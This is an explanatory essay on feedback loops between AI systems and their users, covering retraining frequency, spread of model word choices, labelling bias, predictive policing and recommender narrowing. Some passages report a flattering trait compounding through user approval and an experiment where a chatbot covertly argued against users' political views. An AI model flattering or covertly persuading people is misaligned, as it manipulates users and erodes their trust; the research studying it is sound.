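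Relative speed also affects which side can steer the other. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) imagine a spam filter that retrains every couple of hours, while spammers rewrite their emails once a week. The spammers gain little by beating the current filter, because it will be replaced within hours. They do better by choosing emails that will still get through after the filter has adjusted to them, which makes them the leaders and the filter the follower. Ride-hailing drivers have done something similar by logging off together until the pricing algorithm raised fares. So a platform that retrains faster may become easier for organised users to steer. Zrnic and colleagues prove that in one standard setting both sides prefer the outcome in which the users lead, so this isn't necessarily bad.

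### A small advantage, compounded

Retraining can also change how often a model does something. Suppose that 1% of an assistant's answers have some trait, such as a flattering opening line. Users keep 55% of the answers with the trait and 50% of the rest. The developer trains the next model on the kept answers only, and that model reproduces their mix. Each round then multiplies the odds of the trait by 0.55/0.50, or 1.1. If $p_t$ is the share of answers with the trait after $t$ rounds,

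$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{1}{99} \times 1.1^{\,t}$$

The trait reaches half of all answers when $1.1^t = 99$, which happens after about 49 rounds. That takes about ten days at five hours a round, or about twelve years at one round a quarter.

The trait is hard to notice for the first half of that time. After 24 rounds it still appears in only 9% of answers, and a user who sees it occasionally has no reason to suspect a trend. The trait can spread without anyone wanting it to, because a five-point difference in how often people keep an answer is enough, and most users would be unaware that they had such a preference.

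*Success Can Still Fail* (Ng and Dodgson, 2026) studied a related loop, in which a language model trains on its own successful attempts at a file-cleaning task. The models trained on up to three recent rounds of data instead of only the last one. In the paper's mathematical analysis, including more rounds slows the guaranteed rate of convergence but doesn't change the condition for convergence, so old data slow the loop without making an unstable loop stable.

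### Many small steps or a few large ones

The drop from twelve years to ten days assumes that a five-hour round changes the model as much as a quarterly one does, which could easily be wrong. If a developer instead made each update proportionally smaller, a 10% rise in the odds per quarter would be spread over some 440 rounds, at about 0.02% each, and the trait would still take twelve years to reach half of all answers. On a logarithmic scale, the total change per month is the number of rounds multiplied by the change in each, and automation directly raises only the number of rounds.

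Models that are retrained more often will probably change in smaller steps. Five hours of user behaviour is a smaller and noisier sample than three months of it, and a large update based on noise would damage the model. In Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' proof that a model released after every data point will converge, the steps shrink as training goes on. A system that refits on a year of data also changes little with each new day, because that day makes up less than 0.3% of the data.

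But the steps probably shrink less than proportionally. Methods like the one behind Cursor Tab need reactions to the current version of the model. A developer who releases once a quarter can't safely take a quarter's worth of steps from one batch of reactions, because after the first few steps those reactions are to an outdated version. Frequent releases remove this limit, which is much of their appeal. In the flattery example, too, the factor of 1.1 comes from users, and it applies in full every time the developer refits the model to the latest kept answers, however soon that happens.

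How much retraining frequency matters depends on the training design. The number of rounds matters a great deal if each round refits the model entirely to the newest data, and much less if the updates are small or use data from a long period. Cursor has published the length of Composer's cycle but not how much a typical update changes its behaviour, so outsiders can't tell which case Composer is closer to.

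### Experiments that vary the frequency

The most direct tests are simulations. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared "greedy" deployment, which releases the model after every data point, with "lazy" deployment, which collects progressively more data between releases. When people responded weakly to the model, greedy deployment reached the stable point sooner. When they responded strongly, lazy deployment did better, and it needed far fewer releases. One simulation was of a credit market where applicants adjusted their finances to get a better result from the bank's model. Their response was far stronger than the limit below which theory guarantees convergence. Lazy deployment clearly did better there, because waiting let the model learn properly from one set of reactions before a new release caused the next.

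Brown and colleagues ran a similar credit simulation with memory, in which three groups, each a copy of the same 18,357 borrowers, reacted to the bank's model with different delays. Retraining every round reached the stable point sooner than retraining every third round in all the settings they tried, though it took more retrainings in total when the response was weak or moderate. The faster convergence supports the claim that frequent retraining speeds up the loop even when some people lag behind, although the simulation measured how quickly the models stopped changing, not how much the borrowers changed. Except under the strongest response, both schedules also reached high accuracy long before the models settled, so a bank watching only accuracy could have wrongly concluded that the loop had finished.

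Simulations of recommenders have mostly varied factors other than the retraining interval. Barlacchi and colleagues (2026) retrained once a month for two simulated years and changed how often users followed the recommendations. An earlier version by Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, has a setting for the retraining interval, but its main results compare recommendation algorithms. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) comes closer to studying step size, because it varies how strongly a model responds to feedback at each update. It also varies how much users care about a model's politics, and tests 189 combinations of settings to find where small initial differences between models start to grow.

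Other studies vary the retraining schedule in settings where the model doesn't affect the data. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compared policies over nine annual periods from 2010 to 2018. Regular retraining scored 0.661 on a measure of how well the model ranks cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A policy that intervened only when the data had drifted scored 0.641 at about a quarter of the cost, with one retraining and two lighter adjustments in nine years. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) tests schedules that range from retraining at every new observation to never retraining. Such comparisons can show how much frequent retraining improves accuracy, but not how it affects people. None of these studies varied the retraining interval on a live platform and measured the effect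 on its users.

### What automation certainly shortens

Automation shortens the delay before behaviour that a model has influenced comes back as training data, whatever happens to step sizes. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) described updating a commercial recommender after every interaction as "extremely rare" because the infrastructure was so difficult to build. Sona now trains on most reactions within 45 minutes. Not every company updates its models this quickly. Farina and Perdomo designed their method for organisations with plentiful data but expensive releases, such as a large social media platform that might manage only a few dozen releases a year.

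Removing people speeds up the loop proportionally more when the rest of the round is short. If someone needed a full day to review and approve each new model, a quarterly release would take about 1% longer. Composer's five-hour round would take 29 hours, and the 49 rounds in the flattery example would take two months instead of ten days. Pedreschi and colleagues' clause about "little or no human oversight" is therefore most convincing for loops that are already fast, where human review would be the slowest step.

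Automation also gives people less time to notice a problem before the model changes again. Composer's schedule allows for about 67 new checkpoints between fortnightly audits. If the flattering trait were at 1% on the day of one audit, a level few auditors would remark on, it would reach 86% by the next. With monthly retraining, it could reach only 1.1%. These figures again assume full-sized steps. If the updates are small enough, all 67 checkpoints may behave much alike.

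A single bad update can do harm without compounding, and faster retraining leaves less time to catch it. If a coordinated group of bots floods the log, or an engineer makes a mistake in the reward rule, a quarterly schedule gives people up to three months for a chance to spot the fault before any user gets the resulting model. On a five-hour schedule, the faulty model can be released the same afternoon, and unless an automated test happens to cover that fault, users are the first people who can notice it.

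## Do people change, and does the change reach the next model?

The theory of feedback loops assumes that people change in response to an AI system and that the change ends up in its successor's training data. For a recommender such as Sona, the second assumption holds by design, but it is an open question whether listeners' tastes change or only their clicks. For chatbots, researchers have mostly tested the first assumption.

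### A small bias that grew

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The rate was 57% in the first quarter of the trials and then fell to 52%, so people were partly correcting their bias.

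Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on the 5,000 answers. It answered "more sad" 65% of the time on new groups of faces, probably because the answers it learned from were noisy. People were right only 63% of the time, and when answers are hard to predict from the picture, a network can score better by favouring the more common answer. To check this, they trained the network on correct labels with a three-point tilt towards "more sad", and its bias was also three points. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it answered "more sad" every time. Clicks and thumbs-ups are noisy too, so a model trained on them could exaggerate a slight preference in the same way.

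Next, 50 new people did the task 300 times. Each time, they answered, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. They switched in 33% of the cases where the network disagreed. The share of "more sad" among their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's, rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last, so people had learned the bias and were not just copying the network's answers.

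People did not pass the bias on to each other in this way. Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with participants who had studied the first group's answers. They answered "more sad" 55% of the time, not significantly different from the original 53%, and the people who then saw their answers did not become more biased. The label mattered as well as the content. People who saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person ended at 55%, and so did people who saw human answers labelled as AI.

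The same kind of learning can improve judgement. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right. Working with an algorithm that was always correct reduced the average error of their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Working with one that overestimated by about 25 points raised their estimates by about two points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large. Glickman and Sharot also showed 100 people images of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Afterwards, people picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. A control group that saw abstract patterns did not become more likely to pick white men.

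Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but they tested only one round of the feedback loop and never retrained the network on judgments from the people it had influenced. A second network might have been more extreme, or people might have begun to distrust a system that called nearly everything sad. The study also doesn't establish how long the bias lasts.

### Words that chatbots favour

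Early versions of ChatGPT used the word "delve" far more than people did, and the word soon became more common in scientific abstracts. That doesn't show that anyone's vocabulary changed, because ChatGPT may have written those sentences. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) therefore looked at speech. The enlarged version of the study covers 737,083 hours of podcasts up to April 2026, screened for unscripted conversation.

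A synthetic control provided an estimate of how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. The control was a weighted mix of other words that ChatGPT does not favour but whose past frequency closely tracked that of "delve". In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was 44% more common than this estimate 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so.

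An experiment with 496 people tested whether they would adopt a chatbot's word choices. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. The synonyms were assigned at random, so the chatbot must have caused the difference. The experiment covered only one session, so it doesn't show the effect of months of use.

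The podcast evidence is more open to dispute. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared 22 million words of podcast talk from before and after 2022. It found a moderate overall rise in 20 words associated with AI and no clear change in their synonyms. But "delve" rose only from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, which was not statistically significant, and "realm" and "crucial" became rarer. Many of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so it may have amplified a trend that people started. "Align" may have risen because people were talking about AI alignment. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) found similar long-term trends in 44 years of papers from a computing conference, although average word length stayed almost constant from 1982 to 2020 and then changed abruptly.

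Yakura and colleagues repeated their analysis with 28 earlier, made-up release dates and found no comparable jump. A slow trend is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though the test can't rule out something else that happened at about the same time. The change is small in absolute terms. At the rates Anderson and colleagues measured, it amounts to one or two extra uses of "delve" per million words.

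"Delve" also shows that a loop can correct itself when people notice the habit. After journalists and social media users pointed out the word as a sign of AI, its use in science podcasts fell to 15% below the expected level. Later GPT models also used it less. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) found that "delve" declined in scientific abstracts soon after people drew attention to it in early 2024, while "significant", a less conspicuous word that ChatGPT also overuses, kept rising.

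Researchers had hoped that original human language would keep later models from drifting as more of their training text came from AI. Yakura and colleagues conclude that if people now talk a little like chatbots, human language is drifting too. That seems right in principle, but a few dozen words becoming slightly more common is weak evidence that it has drifted far, and nobody in the study trained a model on the altered speech.

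### Opinions move less in ordinary use

Short experiments often find that AI changes opinions. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search results. Those who read an AI summary reported attitudes closer to its stance. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues with a slanted autocomplete tool, and their attitudes moved towards the tool's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

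Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a much longer experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, in which 3,160 people used the researchers' own chatbot platform for four weeks to get used to it and then for eight more. During those eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point in a hypothetical vote. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

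The main obstacle was that many participants never discussed basic income. After five weeks, the subject had come up in conversation for only a third of the first group, so the researchers added economic news and topic suggestions to the platform. Even then, 40% never encountered it. If the whole effect fell on the other 60%, it would still be only about 0.06 standard deviations each. A compounding loop would require opinions to drift further over time, but weekly surveys showed no sign of this.

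These results are compatible. The short experiments showed everyone the AI's view on a topic the researchers chose, whereas in daily life people rarely discuss any given policy with a chatbot. The low figure therefore applies best to subjects that users seldom raise. It is less reassuring about subjects they raise often, such as work, health or relationships, and about traits such as tone that are present in every answer.

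Two other studies found no significant effect on particular measures of opinion. *DeliberationBench* (2026) analysed 4,088 conversations with six language models and found no effect on the gap between Democrats and Republicans, although earlier group deliberations between people had narrowed it. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people who debated a motion with a chatbot barely changed their opinions compared with people who only read statements (0.12 points, not significant). The chatbot's stated opinion moved by 1.2 points, mostly towards the person's. If a developer trained the next model on those transcripts, its training data would contain many examples of a chatbot giving way and few of a person changing their mind.

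### Are people becoming more alike?

Several studies have tested whether people who write or brainstorm with AI produce more similar work. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that AI help reduced the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect but one based on only six comparisons with 1,017 participants. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that nearly 70% more essays took no side on the question when people relied heavily on a language model. They also asked models to correct only the grammar of essays from 2021, and the edits still changed the meaning.

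This loss of variety seems to depend on how people and companies use AI. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) generated story plots with ten different AI personas instead of one. Writers who received these plots produced stories about as varied as those written without AI. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), participants moved away from the AI's first suggestions as they kept working and recovered much, but not all, of the lost variety.

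AI's influence can also outlast contact with the AI, sometimes for the better. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) followed groups in which people passed problem-solving strategies on to later generations of participants. Groups that included machines earned about as much as all-human groups in the first generation and more in each of the next four.

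A bland essay in the training data affects the next model in much the same way whether the writer's own thinking has become bland or the writer just accepted a chatbot's draft. The difference does matter for people, because they can stop using a tool more easily than they can unlearn a habit.

### How an AI's mistakes get into human labels

Data labeling is one easily observed route from AI to people and back to AI. To save money, developers often have a model suggest labels for training data and pay people to correct them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggested greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Some had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and this extra work made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions.

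Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their demographics did, and sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts. A company that hires AI enthusiasts to check its labels may therefore get worse data.

These errors do more damage than random ones. If ten people make independent mistakes, the mistakes tend to cancel out, but if all ten accept the same wrong suggestion, their agreement makes the label look reliable. Beck and colleagues did not train a model on the labels, so their study shows how a model's errors can enter the training data but not what the next model would learn from them.

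### When an echo counts as evidence

People also repeat what an AI has told them, and a model may then treat the repetition as independent confirmation. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, using artificial puzzles whose correct answers they could calculate.

One puzzle asks whether a valve is open, and the initial probability is 65%. Ava has made eight correct measurements and two wrong ones in the past, which under the study's assumptions makes her next report 75% reliable. She reports that the valve is open. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of her being right to her being wrong:

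$$\frac{0.65}{0.35} \times \frac{0.75}{0.25} \approx 5.6$$

Odds of 5.6 to 1 correspond to a probability of 85%. Cleo then reads Ava's report and repeats that the valve is open without measuring anything, so the probability should stay at 85%. If a model treats Cleo as a second observer as reliable as Ava, it multiplies the odds by three again and reaches 94%. Another repetition treated the same way raises the probability to 98%, even though there has been only one measurement.

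Huang and colleagues trained two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on such puzzles. After eight repetitions of the same evidence, models given ordinary training had odds that were wrong by a factor of about three on average, counting shifts in either direction. A second method also penalised a model for changing its answer when a report only repeated earlier evidence, and for failing to change it by the right amount when the evidence was new. This reduced the drift by about 90% and made the models respond more accurately to new evidence. The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because ordinary training included no examples of pure repetition.

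They then simulated a loop with people in it. The model gives an answer with confidence $c$, which is 0 at a probability of 50% and 1 at certainty. Users' trust $\tau$ and the number of times $m$ that they repeat the answer follow fixed rules:

$$\tau_{\text{new}} = 0.6\,\tau + 0.4\,c, \qquad m = 1 + \min\{2, \lfloor 3\,\tau_{\text{new}}\,c \rfloor\}$$

The brackets $\lfloor\ \rfloor$ mean rounding down. If trust starts at 0.8, a model that gives a probability of 85% gets its answer repeated back twice, and one that gives 95% gets it repeated three times. Overconfidence therefore leads to more repetition, which in turn increases overconfidence. After three rounds without any new evidence, the ordinarily trained Qwen model had drifted by 1.33 on the log-odds scale, so its odds were off by a factor of almost four. With the new method, the drift was 0.38.

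The simulation represents people with two lines of arithmetic. Their repetitions return to the model through its prompt, so its weights never change during the loop. Every report also has an accurate label showing whether it is a repetition, but real users who repeat a chatbot's claim on a forum rarely say where they got it. If the post later becomes training data, a model could make the same mistake with no label to help correct it.

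### Nobody has watched the whole loop

None of these studies follows the same people and the same model through several rounds of real retraining. Glickman and Sharot stopped after one pass. Yakura and colleagues had years of speech but didn't know which speakers used ChatGPT. Velez and colleagues followed the same people for three months but steered the chatbot by changing its instructions rather than retraining it. Anderson and colleagues write that proving AI's influence on language would require tracking individual speakers, their exposure to AI text, and their own use of AI over time.

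Companies that retrain on user data already have most of the necessary records, but outsiders mostly can't get them. This problem extends beyond chatbots to AI used in hiring. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the information scientist Aylin Caliskan says privacy concerns make access to real hiring data "almost impossible," so Caliskan's team used simulated AI recommendations and AI-written résumés instead.

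Independent researchers could still run a small version of this experiment. In Velez and colleagues' study, the stealth group alone had 92,308 sessions with the chatbot, over six times the number of feedback-rich conversations that Kleine Buening and colleagues used to retrain their small models. A similar project could retrain an open model on its participants' chats every few weeks, give half of the participants the updated versions, and leave the other half with the original.

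## What happens when a model sees only the results of its own choices?

A feedback loop can go wrong even if people don't change their behavior in response to it. A bank finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it lends them the money. An employer finds out how well an applicant interviews only after inviting them, which *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) calls a "selective labels" problem. When a model makes these decisions, it gets selective feedback, because its decisions determine which outcomes it can learn from. The missing outcomes are often the ones that would expose a mistake, such as when a rejected loan applicant would have repaid.

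In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that retraining only on accepted cases can lead arbitrarily far from the right model, even when people's behaviour stays exactly the same. This makes the problem separate from performative prediction, in which people respond to the model. In their example, every applicant would repay, but 90% belong to one group and 10% to another. The model has a single weight, and raising it makes the small group look safer and the large group look riskier. With complete data, the best weight is zero, and the bank lends to everyone. If the weight starts even slightly above zero, the bank lends only to the small group. Those borrowers all repay, so retraining pushes the weight to its maximum. If that maximum is 5, the model fits the bank's own records almost perfectly but gives the large group a 0.7% chance of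 repaying.

A real credit model has many weights, so its errors would probably be less extreme. Valdrighi and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no extra loans. For each rejected applicant, the software takes a plausible range of repayment probabilities and trains the model against the worst case in that range. In a lending simulation, this did nearly as well as retraining on everyone's outcomes. The method requires a believable range, but the bank has little evidence about people it has always turned away.

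### Two districts and an urn

Predictive-policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Officers then discover crimes in the places they visit and add them to the records. PredPol, one of the best-known products, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks so that each crime temporarily raises the predicted risk of another in the same area. The model suits earthquakes better because "you have seismographs everywhere", according to a remark quoted in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026).

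*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents the loop as an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in district A and each black ball for one in district B. Every day, a police department with one officer draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. Patrols therefore go to each district in proportion to its recorded crime.

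Suppose a visit to A uncovers a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to true crime, so B should get 52.4% of them. If the urn starts with equal numbers of each colour, the expected discoveries per day are 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.050 in A and 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.055 in B. On average, B therefore gets 52.4% of the new balls, which equals its target share of patrols.

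The trouble starts when those new balls tilt the urn. Once B has 52.4% of the balls, it gets more patrols as well as more crime per patrol, and its share of new balls rises to 54.8%. When B has 54.8% of the balls, it gets 57.1% of the new ones. If $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of balls in the urn, then on average

$$\frac{\text{new balls for B}}{\text{new balls for A}} = \frac{n_B}{n_A} \times \frac{0.11}{0.10}$$

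The ratio among the new balls is always 1.1 times the ratio already in the urn, so the model keeps counting the same small difference. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share eventually approaches 100%. Even if both districts have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely, because early luck determines where the officer goes and the data collected there reinforce that pattern.

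How long the runaway takes depends on how much past data the department uses. If it uses only the latest round of discoveries, the odds in B's favour grow by 10% a round, as they did for the flattering assistant, and B passes 90% of patrols after 24 rounds. If it starts with 100 balls of each colour and keeps every record, B needs about 14,000 discoveries to reach 60% and trillions to reach 90%. With crime rates this close, keeping every record makes the runaway almost harmless. But forecasting software often favours recent data, and Ensign and colleagues trained PredPol on only the previous 180 days in their simulations.

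They also ran the urn with drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The two districts with the most records started with 609 and 379 balls, and estimates of actual drug use implied that the first should get 56.7% of patrols. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate a short memory. Over 1,000 simulated days, the first district's share converged on 100%. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated patrols in Baltimore and similarly found that they covered neighbourhoods less evenly after about a year than on the first day.

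Residents' reports weaken the loop because they arrive from both districts wherever the officer goes. If reports and discoveries count equally in the 10% and 11% example, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B a long-run share of 53.6%, slightly above the correct 52.4%. But this result assumes that residents of both districts report crime at its true rate and that patrols don't affect their reporting.

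### Correcting for where the patrols went

Ensign and colleagues' correction discounts discoveries from heavily patrolled districts. After each discovery, the department draws a second ball and adds a new ball only if the second one is from the other district. Suppose B has 90% of the balls and therefore gets 90% of the patrols. The expected results over 10,000 days are as follows.

| | District A | District B |
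|---|---|---|
| Visits | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Crimes discovered | 100 | 990 |
| Share of discoveries kept | 90% | 10% |
| Balls added | 90 | 99 |

The new balls are in the ratio 10 to 11, the true ratio of the crime rates, although B got nine times as many visits. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two patrol shares, the chance of adding a ball is $s_A \times 0.10 \times s_B$ for A and $s_B \times 0.11 \times s_A$ for B. Both contain $s_A \times s_B$, so dividing one by the other leaves only the crime rates. The urn therefore drifts back towards the right split.

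This version discards 83% of the discoveries. A department could instead keep them all and weight each one in inverse proportion to how often patrols visit the district. Survey statisticians do the same when some people were more likely than others to be sampled. Either method changes only the data fed into the forecasting software, so a police force could use it without access to the software's code. In 300 one-year simulations of PredPol with the correction, the predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct shares.

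The correction removes only the effect of where officers go. If they are more inclined to record an offence in one district than in the other, the weighted data still contain that bias. Weighting also cannot help once patrols to a district have stopped, because there are no discoveries to weight.

### Recommenders that learn from their own lists

A recommender has no direct evidence of whether someone would have liked something it never offered. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports that 80% of viewing hours on Netflix came from recommendations during an experiment on 8.6 million subscribers. So most of what such a platform learns about its users is how they react to its own selections.

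In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) tested the effect of repeated retraining on such data by simulating 100 users whose tastes never change. They compared several algorithms with an ideal recommender that knows exactly how much each user would value each item. When an algorithm trained once, similar users' choices briefly overlapped more than under the ideal recommender, then returned to the ideal level. When it retrained every round, the excess overlap kept growing, with no matching gain in the value users got. Users whose choices had moved closest to those of a similar user also tended to get less value.

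The two cases differ in the number of retrainings and also in when recommendations began, since the repeatedly retrained algorithms started after 10 rounds instead of 50. But a preliminary test by Chaney and colleagues supports their explanation. Weighting the data to offset the recommender's influence, much like the policing correction, made users less alike and gave them more value.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models users whose tastes do change. Each click moves a simulated user's interest in an item slightly, and ignoring the item moves it the other way. For some items, clicks build interest, which makes further clicks more likely. Jiang and colleagues call an interest degenerate if it can drift without limit from where it started. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, this happens to any item the system keeps showing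 forever. Unless it stops showing the item, a recommender can only speed up or slow down the process.

The experiment compared five algorithms that each chose five items at a time from a pool of 100. Random selection changed the user's interests most slowly. Under the other four, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to about five items. Interests changed fastest under the algorithm that knew in advance which items would capture the user's interest and always showed those.

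The obvious remedies had mixed effects:

- Randomness slowed the drift when there was plenty of it. A little randomness sped up an algorithm with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests, which would otherwise have kept showing the user's initial favourites. Random variation helped it come across items that were more habit-forming.
- A larger pool slowed the algorithms that had to learn by trial and error, because they spent longer trying things out. It sped up the two with perfect knowledge by giving them more habit-forming items to choose from.
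- Adding new items at a steady rate stopped the drift under random selection and both trial-and-error algorithms, but not under the two with perfect knowledge.

Real recommenders have to learn by trial and error, so the more hopeful results probably apply to them, though perhaps less so as their predictions improve. The simulation's results also depend on its assumption about how tastes change. Many people get sick of a song after hearing it fifty times, and in a model where people eventually got bored, tastes would not drift without limit.

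### How much would people narrow anyway?

Barlacchi and colleagues simulated eight recommendation algorithms over two years, using data on Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening, and found that each person's consumption became concentrated on fewer items over time. In an earlier study, they had reported in 2025 that the feedback loop made individual consumption more diverse. They explain the difference in the newer study by noting that people who follow recommendations more can have more varied consumption than people who follow them less, even though everyone's variety declines over the two years.

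They attribute the decline to the feedback loop, but their own results make that doubtful. The decline appears at every adoption rate they tested, including zero, where the simulated users ignore the recommender completely. When these users choose for themselves, 40% of the options they consider are their own past favourites and another 40% are generally popular items, so some narrowing is probably built into how they choose.

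The recommender's effect is clearer across the whole population. On the Amazon data, moving from no adoption to full adoption of one algorithm raised the inequality score for item sales from 0.71 to 0.95, where 0 means that all items sell equally and 1 is the maximum. Under three of the algorithms, the average overlap between two people's purchases more than doubled. On Last.fm, the overlap rose by at most 15%. Concentration also grew more slowly over time and seemed to be levelling off, unlike the runaway concentration in the urn.

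Experiments on real platforms offer some evidence that people's own preferences matter more than the algorithm, at least for politics. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of whom watched some far-right videos. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos. One then continued with the videos the person actually watched, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations ended up with videos that were less partisan than the real person's, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. When an account switched to moderate news, far-right videos almost disappeared from its sidebar within about 30 videos, but they took longer to fade from the homepage.

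This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube was pulling its average user towards extremes in 2021 and 2022. It is weaker evidence against narrowing in general, since someone can watch politically moderate videos about the same three subjects every day. Earlier recommendations may also have shaped those people's preferences before the experiment. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2015 study of Facebook in which users' choices likewise contributed more to political echo chambers than the algorithm did. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), however, describes one study that found a filter bubble on YouTube, especially for right-leaning users, and another that found the site favoured mainstream channels.

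Part of the confusion is that people worry about both filter bubbles, in which people with different tastes drift further apart, and homogenisation, in which everyone becomes more alike. In the simulations in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024), algorithms based on past consumption produced a weaker filter bubble than simpler baselines. This is compatible with Chaney and colleagues' result, because a recommender that makes people more alike also stops them from drifting apart.

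Simpler recommenders aren't necessarily better for variety either. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that if Netflix went back to an older technique called matrix factorisation, engagement would fall by 4% and viewing would become much less diverse. Recommending whatever is popular would cut engagement by 12% and reduce diversity.

### What exploration costs and what it buys

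Exploration means sometimes choosing an option because its outcome is uncertain, so that the system learns about things it would otherwise never try. The simplest method is to show some items at random. How much exploration reduces performance depends heavily on how much the system explores and how well it chooses what to try. The same Netflix study estimates that entirely random recommendations would cut engagement by 16%, with almost no gain in diversity. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, making 8% of decisions at random lowered the expected score by about 0.5%. *Online Matching* (2023) reports that a video recommender that explores new uploads selectively lost only 0.05% of overall engagement.

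The benefits of exploration are harder to measure. In an ordinary A/B test, a video that becomes popular through exploration in one group is then available to the other group too, so the comparison misses much of the gain. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, avoided this problem on a Google short-video platform by splitting the videos as well as the users. One group had slots reserved for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had enough positive reactions, it had to compete without them. Over three months, about 50% more videos in this group than in the other went on to pass each popularity threshold from 10,000 to 10 million positive reactions.

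Su and colleagues tested whether users benefit from a larger choice of videos by hiding a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. This is indirect evidence for exploration, because hiding videos at random also removes established favourites. In a more direct six-week test, a system that favoured videos whose predicted appeal was uncertain increased the number of satisfied daily users, and users reacted positively to 1.25% more topics.

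Random exploration doesn't always help. In *From Waste to Discovery*, Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested it on the shopping platform Taobao by adding random videos from categories that a user hadn't seen for 15 days. Users discovered 0.12% more categories and watched 0.17% fewer videos, and neither change was statistically significant. The existing model overestimated clicks by 14.7% in unfamiliar categories, compared with 4.2% in familiar ones. The team did much better by going back to unfamiliar videos that the model had scored highly in the past 30 days but never had room to show. Users discovered 3.47% more categories and watched 2.62% more videos to the end.

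This is an easy way to give people more variety, but it does less to correct selective feedback. It recovers only videos the model already rated highly, so a video the model wrongly scores near zero stays hidden. To find that mistake, the system has to show some videos the model expects to fail, which is the kind of exploration users are least likely to enjoy.

On a video platform, such a test wastes a few seconds of a viewer's time. But a bank that wants to learn about the applicants it usually rejects has to lend to some of them, and those who can't repay may end up with debts and a damaged credit record. The test mostly benefits later applicants whom the bank would otherwise have turned down.

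## What happens when user approval becomes the training signal?

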